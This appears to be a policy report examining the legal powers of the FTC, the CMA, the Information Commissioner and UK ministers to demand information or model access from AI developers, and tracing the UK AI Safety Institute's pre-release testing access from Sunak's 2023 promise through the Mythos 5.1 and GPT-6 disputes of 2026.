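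A settlement could have given officials more than the demand did. The FTC often ends a case with a consent decree, in which a company accepts conditions on its future conduct, and Alston & Bird thought such a decree might affect how OpenAI developed its products. OpenAI could have agreed to let outsiders test new models before release, which section 20 gives the FTC no clear power to demand. The FTC can also seek a harsher remedy, which lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. In its 2023 cases against Amazon and Ring, it sought the deletion of improperly obtained data and any models built with that data. The FTC might therefore have a better legal basis for forcing a developer to destroy a model than for forcing it to let officials use one.

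### The separate investigation of 2026

As far as the public record shows, the investigation of several developers that the FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 is separate from its 2023 investigation of OpenAI. The 2023 investigation was mainly about personal data and false statements, and the public learned of it from a leak. The FTC has not said whether the newer investigation is drawing on anything OpenAI gave it in 2023.

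If the investigation covers the hacking attempts that the companies had recently disclosed, the FTC could ask about cyberattacks that models had attempted. Those attempts would be a much firmer basis for a CID than the fear that GPT-4 might help someone attempt a cyberattack. Its staff could also rely on the 2023 resolution, which remains in force until November 2033. But the FTC has not published any demands from this investigation, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has asked for more than documents and answers this time.

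## UK competition powers and other UK information notices

On 4 May 2023, ten weeks before the FTC's demand to OpenAI leaked, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a review of foundation models. The CMA is the closest British counterpart to the FTC because it enforces both competition and consumer law. It had legal powers to make companies answer questions, but it seems to have relied on voluntary responses for the review, and it is not known to have used those powers on any AI developer in the year after ChatGPT's release.

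### What the CMA could demand, and when

An official who wanted the CMA to question a developer had four provisions to consider.

| Provision | What had to be true first | What the CMA could demand |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise Act 2002, section 5 | The information related to the CMA's own work | Nothing, because companies could decline |
| Enterprise Act 2002, section 174 | The CMA had published a market study notice, or had begun or was considering a market investigation | Documents, business information and testimony |
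| Enterprise Act 2002, section 109 | The CMA had referred a merger for an in-depth inquiry, or might do so | Documents, business information and testimony |
| Competition Act 1998, section 26 | The CMA had reasonable grounds to suspect an anti-competitive agreement or the abuse of a dominant position | Documents, information and explanations of documents |

The CMA publishes a market study notice to formally announce that it is examining whether a market works badly for consumers. It then has six months to say whether it proposes a fuller market investigation, and twelve months to publish its report. The CMA can conduct a market study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law, as the FTC can with a study under section 6(b).

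Once the CMA has published the notice, section 174 of the *Enterprise Act 2002* lets it summon witnesses, question them under oath and demand documents. The CMA can also require any business to supply "estimates, forecasts, returns or other information". This could have helped an official worried about cyberattacks, because the CMA could have demanded a forecast of the next model's programming skill, like the one OpenAI had made for GPT-4.

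As with a BIS survey, the official could have argued that a power to demand forecasts also covers other new work, such as running a list of prompts. But a court would probably have treated a proper hacking test differently from a forecast, because the test may take specialists several weeks, while a forecast takes some arithmetic.

Section 174 is less useful for getting the model itself. Under it, producing a document includes producing a "legible and intelligible copy" of information recorded in another form. The official could have called a model's weights recorded information, but a printout of billions of numbers wouldn't be intelligible, which suggests that Parliament had ordinary computer records in mind. The section doesn't mention the use of a service, so it offers no better basis for demanding an account on the developer's system.

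The CMA can use section 109 notices to help investigate mergers, as the amending text in Better Regulation's *Investigation powers* sets out. Microsoft's January 2023 investment in OpenAI was the obvious candidate for such an investigation, but the CMA did not ask for comments on the partnership until December 2023. In March 2025, it concluded that the partnership was not a merger it could review.

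The CMA can issue a section 26 notice only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect wrongdoing. It can use the notice to make a company's present and former employees explain a document, which would help if a test report were badly written. Related sections let the CMA question individuals and enter business premises without a warrant, but these also require reasonable grounds for suspicion.

A company that ignored a section 26 notice in 2023 without a reasonable excuse faced a fixed penalty of up to £30,000 and a further penalty of up to £15,000 for each day of delay. The same limits applied to merger and market study notices. If OpenAI had refused to answer for the seven months before it released GPT-4, the largest possible penalty would have been about £3.2 million, a tiny fraction of Microsoft's investment in the company. The law treated lying more severely than refusing to answer, making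 it a crime to falsify documents or give false information in reply to a section 26 notice.

Parliament has since raised the penalties. From January 2025 the CMA could fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide turnover for ignoring a notice, plus up to 5% of its daily turnover for each day of delay.

### The 2023 review of foundation models

The CMA conducted the review under section 5, its "general review function", according to its press notice. The timetable on the CMA's case page for *AI Foundation Models* (2023) lists no market study notice, and without one the CMA could not have used section 174. In the launch document, *AI Foundation Models: Initial review* (2023), the CMA said it would hold meetings with, and send "short information requests" to, developers, researchers, suppliers of computing power and data, customers and investors. It also invited anyone interested to write in by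 2 June. The document contained no threat of a penalty for not replying, so the replies were almost certainly voluntary.

Companies had a reason to be careful about what they volunteered, because the CMA warned in its launch document that it might use their information in competition or consumer cases, or pass it to another regulator. A developer that described a weakness in its safeguards would have been giving an enforcement agency evidence it could use against the developer.

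More than 70 organisations and individuals took part, including developers, businesses that used their models, consumer groups and academics. The CMA published its findings on 18 September 2023, four and a half months after it began. The FTC, which used compulsory orders, took almost twelve months to report on AI partnerships, partly because it asked for much more than the CMA did.

The CMA's *AI Foundation Models: Initial Report* (2023) describes how developers said they tested their models. They said they filtered training data, ran red-team exercises, worked with outside evaluators and sometimes released a model to a few users first. The CMA did not name the developer behind most of these statements or publish the test results. One unnamed developer had offered models for research or non-commercial use only, and said that accidental leaks had the benefit of increasing public scrutiny.

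"Access" in the report usually means a business's ability to buy or build on a model, because the CMA feared that a few large companies might shut out their rivals. The CMA also noted that academics and outside auditors might not get enough access to develop independent measures of quality, and listed this among the ways the market could go wrong for consumers. If nobody outside the developer could measure how often a model made things up, customers could not compare products and developers would have less reason to improve them.

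The CMA also recommended looking for ways to let regulators "audit, interrogate and understand" foundation models. It was already discussing this with the data protection, communications and financial regulators through a joint body, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which had published a paper on auditing algorithms in 2022. So by September 2023 the CMA had publicly identified the same gap that worried ministers, but had not announced that it would demand access to any model.

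On 5 October 2023, Ofcom, the communications regulator, referred the cloud computing market to the CMA for investigation, as it had proposed. The CMA had said that such an investigation might cover what foundation model developers need from cloud companies. The referral allowed it to use section 174 to compel answers from Microsoft and Amazon, which had invested in OpenAI and Anthropic respectively and also supplied them with cloud computing. Officials might have learned how much computing power the developers were buying. However, the investigation was about whether cloud customers could switch suppliers, and it lasted until July 2025.

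### Why a competition purpose suits safety testing badly

In its launch document, the CMA said it would not focus on the risks of artificial general intelligence, or on most questions of whether AI systems would do what their designers intended. It thought other authorities or the government were better placed to deal with them. This was a sensible division of work, but in 2023 none of those authorities had the power to test frontier models either.

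Even if the CMA had wanted to help, the law would have made it difficult. A section 174 notice must state its purpose, and a section 26 notice must describe the investigation behind it. If the CMA had asked for the results of hacking tests, the developer's lawyers would have asked which competition problem they were relevant to.

The CMA could have justified some questions about safety testing as part of a market study. Its report said that competition might not lead companies to invest enough in AI safety. A study could have examined whether rivalry was making developers shorten their tests, and asked how long each company had spent on testing, who had set the release date, and whether anyone had asked for more time. The answers would have been valuable to officials. A request for the test results would have been harder to justify, though the CMA could have said it needed some of them to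 judge whether the testing was adequate. Once it had those results, it would have been very hard to justify having its own staff try to write exploits with a model as part of a competition study.

In consumer law, the Consumer Protection from Unfair Trading Regulations 2008 prohibited misleading claims. The CMA pointed out in its report that they might in some circumstances cover a developer that supplied its model to other businesses. A company that falsely advertised its chatbot as unable to produce attack code might have broken the regulations. But they concerned the promotion, sale and supply of products, so they would have been as hard to apply to an unannounced model as the FTC's rules on deception. The CMA also had to take each consumer case to court at the time, because it could not itself decide that a company had broken consumer law.

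The two aims can also conflict. A safety official might want the leading developers to agree to delay a risky model, while a competition official would ask whether the agreement restricted supply. The CMA welcomed the developers' work on safety but warned that companies cooperating with rivals had to make sure the terms were lawful. It acknowledged a similar tension over models with published weights, which help smaller companies compete but are easier for criminals to use.

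Officials elsewhere in government might not have seen the answers a developer gave the CMA. Part 9 of the Enterprise Act restricts what the CMA may disclose, and breaking its rules can lead to up to two years in prison. The CMA can share information with other regulators for certain legal purposes, or with the company's consent. The Foundation Model Taskforce, which ministers set up in 2023 to work on frontier AI, had no regulatory powers, so it would probably have needed the developer's consent to see the answers.

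### American parents and British offices

The CMA's power to question foreign companies mattered in 2023 because OpenAI and Anthropic were both based in San Francisco. For almost the whole year, the leading judgment was against the CMA on this point.

The dispute arose from an investigation the CMA opened in March 2022 into whether carmakers had colluded over the recycling of old vehicles. The CMA sent section 26 notices that covered BMW's and Volkswagen's British companies, their German parents and every other company in each group. BMW's British company handed over what it had but said it could not obtain its parent's documents. The parent refused to answer, arguing that the CMA had no power over it and that complying might breach German and EU data protection law. In December 2022 the CMA imposed the largest penalty available, according to the summary of the appeal in the Competition Appeal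 Tribunal's *Bayerische Motoren Werke AG*. The penalty came eight months after the notice, which is longer than OpenAI kept GPT-4 before releasing it.

BMW appealed and Volkswagen sought judicial review. On 8 February 2023 the tribunal and the High Court ruled for both in a single judgment. Section 26 lets the CMA send a notice to "any person", but British courts presume that Parliament does not intend its laws to bind foreigners abroad unless it indicates that it does. The judges therefore read the words as "any person with a connection to the UK". The German parent companies had no branch or office in the UK. The CMA had argued that a notice to one company in a group bound all the others, which the judges called "aggressively extraterritorial".

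After the ruling, the CMA could still require a British company to hand over everything in its control, including documents it kept abroad and those held by subsidiaries it controlled. The company also had to tell the rest of its group about the notice. According to the law firm Ashurst, the carmakers had not disputed that their British companies had to produce foreign documents those companies could access.

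An official who wanted information from Google DeepMind could have relied on this. The company had its headquarters in London and developed models there, so its own files would have contained much of what the official wanted. OpenAI would have been harder to reach. It announced its first foreign office, in London, only in late June 2023. If that office was a branch, the American company itself would have had a connection to the UK, but if it was a separate British company, the CMA could have demanded only what that company controlled.

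It is less clear who controls a document in an AI company than in a car company. A researcher in London may be able to open a test report stored in California, and the official could have argued that the British subsidiary therefore had the report. OpenAI could have replied that permission to read a file does not give the subsidiary the right to hand it to a regulator. It could also have limited which files its London staff could open.

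The ruling covered only section 26, but section 174 also uses the words "any person", and a judge would have started from the same presumption. Some details of section 174 also suggest that it was meant for British witnesses. For example, nobody has to travel more than ten miles to give evidence unless the CMA pays or offers the necessary expenses.

In *CMA v Volkswagen AG & BMW AG*, decided on 17 January 2024, the Court of Appeal reversed the earlier ruling. The judges reasoned that the law against cartels plainly covers foreign companies that agree to fix a British market, as does the CMA's power to open an investigation, so it would make little sense for the power to ask for evidence to stop at the border. If it did, companies could avoid investigation by conspiring abroad, which the judges called "a gaping lacuna" in the CMA's powers.

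The Court of Appeal also accepted the CMA's argument that a notice to a corporate group binds the whole group, according to Brick Court Chambers (2024), whose barristers appeared on both sides. An American developer could no longer have refused a notice on the grounds that its London office lacked the documents.

The CMA's lawyer admitted that enforcement abroad would remain difficult. She said raiding premises in another country was "out of the question", and the CMA would need a court's permission to collect an unpaid penalty there. She also told the judges that the CMA "frequently" sent section 26 notices abroad. Many foreign companies presumably answer without testing the law because they want to keep doing business in Britain.

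In theory, the Court of Appeal was explaining what section 26 had always meant, so a notice sent in June 2023 to a San Francisco developer suspected of wrongdoing would have been lawful. But nobody could have known that at the time, and the developer could have cited the February 2023 judgment and refused to answer. A careful official would have advised against sending the notice. The pending appeal gave the CMA only a little leverage, because a company that refused that summer could not be sure the judgment would stand.

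After the reversal, Volkswagen said it would ask to appeal to the Supreme Court, according to Travers Smith's *Extraterritorial reach of CMA information gathering powers* (2024). Ashurst reported that the government had responded to the original ruling by amending a bill already before Parliament to expressly confirm the CMA's power to gather information abroad. The Enterprise Act now has a section on sending section 174 notices to people outside the UK.

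### A bill with a power to order a test

That bill was the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill, which the government introduced in April 2023. It would give the CMA a power closer to model access than any in existing British law. The CMA could require certain companies to perform a demonstration or test it specified, or to treat some of their users differently from usual so that it could see the effects.

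Under the older powers, a developer could object that a regulator was entitled to existing information but not to new experiments. The bill removed that objection for the companies it covered, and also let the CMA require a company to generate information. Separate provisions gave the CMA a power of access, which would help it supervise a test, and let it commission reports from "skilled persons", who might include a specialist testing organisation.

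For the cyberattack question, the CMA could have ordered a company to run a series of prompts on a version of its model without safeguards while officials watched. It might even have specified that CMA experts would choose each new prompt after reading the previous reply, which would have overcome the main weakness of written questions. The company would still have operated the model and kept the weights.

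The power had two major limits. First, it applied only to companies that the CMA had designated as having "strategic market status", or was investigating for possible designation. To qualify, a company needed substantial and entrenched market power and a strategic position in a digital activity linked to the UK. It also needed a turnover of more than £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, easily passed the turnover test in 2023, but OpenAI and Anthropic fell far short of it.

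Second, the CMA could use the power only for its work on digital markets. To require a hacking test, it would have had to explain how the test would help it decide whether a company had market power or was treating customers and rivals fairly. A demonstration of how a search engine ranks AI-written answers would fit that purpose well, but a test of whether the underlying model can write an exploit would not.

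The official could not have used the bill in 2023. It was still in the House of Commons when the CMA published its foundation models report that September. It became law in May 2024, and its digital markets powers took effect in January 2025.

The bill may even have weakened the case for reading older powers broadly. If "information" in section 174 already covered tests, a developer could ask why Parliament needed to mention them separately. The government could answer that Parliament often spells out what an older law leaves implied, but the developer would probably have had the better argument, because the bill gave the new power over a few very large companies rather than businesses in general.

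The CMA has since used the new regime on products that contain AI. In October 2025 it designated Google in general search. The designation covers the AI-written summaries and the conversational "AI Mode" in Google's search engine, but not the Gemini assistant. The CMA is not known to have ordered any company to demonstrate or test a frontier model.

### Data protection notices

The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, could act against an AI developer under existing law. Language models are trained on text that contains information about real people, and users type more of it into chatbots. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the Commissioner can send an "information notice" to demand information he reasonably needs for his work, and an "assessment notice" to check whether an organisation is complying with the law.

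An assessment notice can require an organisation to let the Commissioner's staff onto its premises, show them documents and equipment, make employees available for interview, and let them watch it process personal data. An official could have argued that a model processes personal data whenever it answers a question about a named person, and that the Commissioner's staff could therefore watch it do so. The staff could perhaps also have suggested questions, although the Act refers to observing the processing, not directing it.

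This was probably the strongest British power in force in 2023 for seeing a model in use. The penalties were much larger than the CMA's. A company that ignored either kind of notice risked a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The law can apply to a foreign company that offers services to people in the UK, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT. It was less clear whether the law covered an American developer's unreleased model, which had no British users. An inspection in San Francisco would also have been impractical for the Commissioner, as it would for the CMA.

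The Commissioner could also have assessed only data protection, such as whether a model revealed people's addresses or whether its developer had kept their data secure. A model that handled personal data properly would have passed his assessment even if it wrote excellent attack code. His staff commit an offence if they disclose confidential information without lawful authority, so he would have needed that authority to pass confidential findings to a team of cyber experts.

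On 6 October 2023 the Commissioner issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap, whose My AI chatbot was built on a frontier model from OpenAI. He was concerned that Snap had not properly assessed the chatbot's privacy risks, particularly for children, before releasing it. Snap produced a fuller risk assessment, and the Commissioner closed the case in May 2024 without a penalty. The case shows that a regulator can use ordinary law to make a company examine a chatbot more carefully, but it concerned Snap's privacy paperwork and began after the chatbot's release.

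### Investment security notices

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 is meant to protect national security, which is not the purpose of the CMA's or the Information Commissioner's powers. It lets ministers examine deals that might threaten national security, and they can demand information and summon witnesses to do so. If they find a risk, they can block a deal or impose conditions on it.

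Ministers can use these powers only when there is a deal, so they could not have used them on a developer that trained a model and kept it. The Act covers deals that give someone control or influence over an organisation or asset. Assets include ideas and information with economic value, which could cover a model's weights. If a developer had sold or licensed its weights to another company, ministers might have been able to investigate, provided that the asset had enough connection with the UK.

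Buyers must notify the government of some acquisitions in seventeen sensitive fields, including artificial intelligence. In 2023 the definition of this field covered only AI for identifying or tracking people, objects and events, for advanced robotics, and for cybersecurity. A general-purpose language model did not clearly fit any of these groups, even though someone might use it for all three. Ministers could still "call in" a deal outside the definition if they reasonably suspected a risk to national security.

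Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is one deal that ministers might have reviewed. OpenAI was American but supplied services to people in Britain, so it could have counted as a relevant organisation. If the investment gave Microsoft material influence over OpenAI's policy, ministers could have called it in and asked what Microsoft was getting, including its rights to GPT-4. They would have had 30 working days to assess the deal, with a possible extension of another 45 and more time by agreement. Those 75 working days are about half the seven months between the end of GPT-4's training and its release.

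Ministers would have struggled to turn those answers into a right to test the model, because a condition must address a risk that arises from the acquisition. GPT-4 could write the same attack code whatever share of OpenAI Microsoft owned, so the investment did not create that risk. The argument would have been stronger if the buyer had been a company under a hostile state's influence, because the sale would have put the model in more dangerous hands. Ministers could then have wanted to know exactly what the model could do before deciding whether to allow the sale.

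## The June 2023 promise of priority access to the UK and what it delivered

British ministers had no legal notice suited to testing an unreleased model, but in June 2023 the prime minister announced that they would get access without one. Rishi Sunak had met the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 May. According to the official account, they discussed voluntary measures the companies were considering, and the companies agreed to work with the government. On 12 June, at London Tech Week, Sunak said all three had promised the UK priority access.

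### One sentence in a speech

Sunak said the companies had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". He said this would help build better evaluations (tests of what a model can do) and help the government understand the opportunities and risks. He gave no other details.

Early access lets officials use a model before the public can, while priority access might only put them ahead of other customers for a model already on sale, perhaps with a free account and a higher usage limit. Because Sunak joined the two with "or", a company could have kept the promise by giving only priority access.

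Sunak did not name any models either. OpenAI could have met the promise by supplying GPT-4, which it had been selling for three months, and kept its next model to itself. He also did not say what kind of access he meant, so an ordinary account with all the model's safeguards in place would have satisfied his wording.

Sunak's stated purpose fits research into better evaluations more closely than it fits checking whether a particular new model is dangerous. Researchers who want to build better evaluations need models to practise on, but last year's model may be good enough. A government that wants to know whether a new model is dangerous needs that model, in close to its final form, early enough to act on the test results before launch.

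It was also unclear who would get the access. Sunak had just mentioned the £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce, so he presumably meant its staff. But Tech Monitor reported that the companies would offer early access to "UK researchers", which could include people at universities. Sunak did not say what a company would have to do if testers found something alarming, or what the government would do if a company never provided access.

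A week after the speech, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that nobody outside the talks knew what the companies had pledged to share. It also warned that, without a legal framework, the companies could influence how the government approached the safety of their products. That concern was fair, because a government that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason not to annoy it.

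### What the companies put in writing

The government did not publish a written agreement with any of the three companies, and none has become public since. The main evidence of what the companies promised is therefore a sentence by a politician who wanted to present Britain as a leader in AI safety and would not have to carry out the promise himself.

When ministers launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 2 November 2023, the UK government published supportive comments from senior executives at seven AI and cloud companies. None of the executives mentioned giving the institute a model before release. Dario Amodei of Anthropic looked forward to "partnering closely" with the institute, and Sam Altman of OpenAI to working with it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind hoped it would speed up work on safety tests, and Nick Clegg of Meta offered help with benchmarks.

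On 21 July 2023, less than six weeks after Sunak's speech, the White House published voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed to test new models before release, partly through independent experts, for dangers including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4. American officials had a published text to refer to, and the FTC might have helped if a company broke its word. But each company could choose its own independent experts, and no government agency gained a right to use a model. The British promise was much vaguer, but it did offer a government access to the models.

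### What British officials had by the summit

In June 2023 the British government had too few staff to test an unreleased model properly. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the Taskforce and then AISI (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025), recalled in AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the department responsible for AI employed only one AI researcher when he arrived that month. For the first few months, a company could have withheld access without delaying any testing.

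The Taskforce spent the summer and autumn recruiting. Its progress reports of September and October 2023 were mostly about the researchers it had hired, its advisory board and its partnerships with outside testing organisations. Anthropic released Claude 2 on 11 July, a month after the promise, and nothing on the public record shows that British officials had access to it before its release.

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, Sunak described the access as something Britain already had. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023), he welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". He did not say which models or what officials could do with them.

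The same speech suggests that the access had not included testing before release. Sunak exaggerated when he claimed that only the developers had tested new models until then, but he would hardly have overlooked his own Taskforce if it had just tested one. Officials probably had some form of priority access to models that the public could already use. That would have kept the June promise as Sunak had worded it and helped the Taskforce develop its tests, but it would not have shown whether the next model was safe to release.

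### What the Bletchley agreement added

On the second day of the summit, ten governments, the European Union and ten AI companies or divisions took part in a session on safety testing. Sunak called the result a "landmark agreement" to work together to test new models before release. The UK Government's press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* described it as a plan for testing models before and after deployment, with a role for governments.

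The full text is more cautious than either description. It is a statement by the session's chair, which the companies did not sign, and it appears in the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. They acknowledged that new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment, and expressed a "shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice. No company committed to giving a model to AISI or any other government body.

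The statement improved on the June promise in some respects. It was public, it expressly covered testing before deployment, and it included companies that had made no promise to Britain in June, such as Meta, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Mistral AI and xAI. It also set the government a target of having AISI's testing process ready in time for the models due in 2024.

The text agreed at Bletchley included a passage that was awkward for the UK. In it, governments recognised their growing role in ensuring external evaluation of frontier models "developed within their countries", in line with local law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta develop their models mainly in the United States, so on this wording the US government would oversee the testing of those models and the UK government would be responsible mostly for Google DeepMind's. A company that wanted to deal only with American testers could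 therefore say that it was acting consistently with the text. Countries where companies deployed a model were still responsible for protecting their own citizens, and governments planned to share test results where they could do so safely.

British officials could have used the same text to argue the opposite, because they were responsible for protecting British users and the participants had praised collaboration between governments. Neither side could have taken the argument to court.

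### Politico's report and the institute's account

In February 2024, the Financial Times reported that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were pressing AISI to say how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found risks, according to a summary in The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*. By then AISI had begun testing existing models and had access to unreleased ones, such as Google's Gemini Ultra. Companies could still release models that AISI had found to be risky.

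In April, Politico published a more damaging account based largely on unnamed sources. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, summarised it in its newsletter. According to its summary, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all failed to share their models with AISI before deployment, and only Google DeepMind had given it pre-deployment access. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the Center called the most powerful language model then publicly available, without a British test beforehand. The Center concluded that the Bletchley commitments appeared to have fallen through.

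AISI gave its own account on 20 May, just before the next international summit, in Seoul. It said it had tested a frontier model before deployment, as the chancellor had already announced in the Budget. It also reported "real engagement" from the leading companies on pre-deployment testing and promised to share more later. The other results it published that day came from publicly available models, which it could test without any promise of access. Its testers had got past the safeguards on those models with even basic techniques.

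The two accounts are compatible, although people at the time treated them as contradictory. AISI said it had tested "a frontier model", in the singular, and did not name the developer. If that model was Gemini Ultra or another from Google DeepMind, AISI's claim matches Politico's. "Real engagement" could mean negotiations over access as easily as access itself. AISI had good reason to list its successes just before a summit, and it would surely have wanted to say so if OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all supplied models by then. Politico was therefore probably right about who had given access by April 2024.

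The case that the companies broke a promise is weaker. People who looked for the commitment online found only the chair's statement, which does not bind any company to submit anything. Some of them also reported that people inside the companies had privately denied that any such commitment existed. Those denials are anonymous and, like Sunak's account, came from interested parties. They would not count for much alone, but they match the published text.

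The June promise is better evidence of a commitment by OpenAI and Anthropic, though Meta was not part of it. But even if Anthropic gave AISI no access before releasing Claude 3, it could have pointed to the words "or priority" and offered quick access afterwards. The companies plainly fell short of what Sunak had led the public to expect, but nobody has shown that they broke a term they had agreed to.

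In a report of 28 May 2024, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said it was concerned by suggestions that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before deployment. It wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused and to give the developer's reasons. The committee said such a refusal would contradict what was agreed at Bletchley, which reads more into the chair's statement than its words support. Naming developers was still a sensible remedy for a voluntary scheme, because bad publicity was about the only penalty available.

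### The companies' reasons for holding back

Clegg told Politico that AI companies could not go through a separate procedure in every country, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American AI safety institute. This objection would be serious if dozens of governments wanted their own tests, but it was less convincing in April 2024, when few governments could test a frontier model. Britain had more than 30 technical researchers in place or about to start, and the American institute was only a few months old.

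Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, supported testing before deployment in principle but said it was very hard to put into practice. Testers must either work on an unfinished model or accept very little time with a finished one. Someone also has to build a secure connection, supply staff to answer questions and set aside computing power that paying customers would otherwise use. The companies' questions to AISI in February reflected a further difficulty, which is that a company gives up control of its launch date if it agrees to a test without knowing how long it will last.

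Secrecy was also a concern, because rivals and investors would greatly value knowing what an unreleased model can do, or even when it is coming out, and every additional outside tester could leak that information. A government tester can offer security clearances and strict rules, but the company has to trust that they will work.

Google DeepMind faced all these problems too, but it still gave AISI some access. Its London headquarters probably helped. The company could send staff across the city to fix a technical problem, and it had more to lose than a San Francisco company from a dispute with the British government.

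AISI's plans in spring 2024 partly addressed the objections. In April the British and American governments signed an agreement for their two institutes to work together on testing, so that a developer might satisfy both with one round of tests. AISI also announced an office in San Francisco, close to OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Testing becomes routine

Access improved within weeks of the committee's report. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said that AISI had tested the model before deployment and shared the results with its American counterpart. In August the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It planned to work with AISI on these models.

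The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released that December, and published the results. Both tests covered biology, cyberattacks and software development. The institutes cautioned that they had limited time. These reports are much better evidence than anything from the first year of the promise, because the testers themselves described what they had done to a named model.

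The record for 2025 is less clear. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without the usual details of its safety tests, and in August about 60 British parliamentarians complained that this broke a pledge the company had made at the Seoul summit. Google replied that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through safety checks by outside testers such as AISI. This left unclear whether AISI had access to the model before its public release.

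*ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule* (Olson, 2025) quoted Sunak, by then out of office, as saying in November 2025 that companies such as OpenAI were "working really well" with the London testers, and that the right course was not to regulate. He had a reasonable case for 2024 and most of 2025, because AISI had tested important models before release without Parliament passing a law to require it.

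In April 2026 AISI published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. It was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Officials in 2023 who wanted to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack were hoping for this kind of result. No written answer to a survey or a study order would have been as convincing, because the testers had watched the model complete the simulated attack.

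It is harder to say whether this counts as testing before release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of approved partners and did not put it on general sale, so AISI had the model before the general public but not necessarily before the partners. The phrase "before release" is less informative to officials than it was in 2023, because developers are keeping more of their strongest models for selected customers.

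### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, again for approved partners only, and AISI had not tested it. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit the model. The Financial Times first reported this, citing British officials, and added that comparable American organisations had received access.

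The Financial Times called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. That contradicts Politico's account of Claude 3. The Financial Times may have meant the first time since such tests became routine, which would fit the rest of the record.

It is well established that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. In a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, said Anthropic had "made clear" that no organisation outside the US had access to the model when it was released. He also said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release that same month. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the letter, and its *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* quotes the Cabinet Office making the same point about Astra.

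Anthropic's reason is much less certain. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that the company did not give AISI an explanation. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the Financial Times story, says that some Whitehall officials suspected Anthropic had acted at the US government's request, but had no confirmation. It also quotes Anthropic as saying that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible. This suggests that Washington had some say, particularly since it had briefly restricted exports of two earlier Anthropic models in June. By October, LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presented the American request as the established cause, which is more than the public evidence supports.

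The evidence of an American request is better for the next group of models. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior American official defended the request to Politico, saying "they're American companies", and said it had been the policy for every new frontier model. ITPro asked both companies to confirm the report but had no reply by the time it published.

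If that was the policy for every model, AISI may have been able to test Astra because the Americans finished with it early enough. The UK can still test a model before launch if the US goes first, provided that the developer leaves enough time. But if the developer releases a model soon after finishing it, the UK may not be able to test it until the public already has access.

The dispute was partly expected in London. According to Minval Politika, the Financial Times had reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest AI.

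### The October reversal

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced on 12 October that Britain had kept its access. In a speech quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he said the government had worked for several weeks with the US government and the developers to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. Talks took place at a gathering of AI developers hosted by King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland, and at the UN General Assembly in New York. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that Narayan had lobbied for the change.

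The only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which AISI was already evaluating. The reported White House request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example does not show that AISI had received the models in dispute. He did not list the others, and ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* pointed out.

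When reporters asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Neither government appears to have published terms, so outsiders do not know whether the White House gave up its wish to test first or only agreed to finish sooner.

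### The record by model

The table covers the models for which there is public evidence about AISI's access. "Release" means the developer's launch, even if only selected customers could use the model.

| Model and developer | Date of release | Did AISI have it before release? | Source | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra, Google | February 2024 | Yes | The Verge Today, relaying the Financial Times | Moderate. The account is second-hand and does not describe the tests |
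| Claude 3, Anthropic | March 2024 | Reportedly not | Center for AI Safety, relaying Politico | Moderate. Politico used unnamed sources, but AISI's own account is consistent with theirs |
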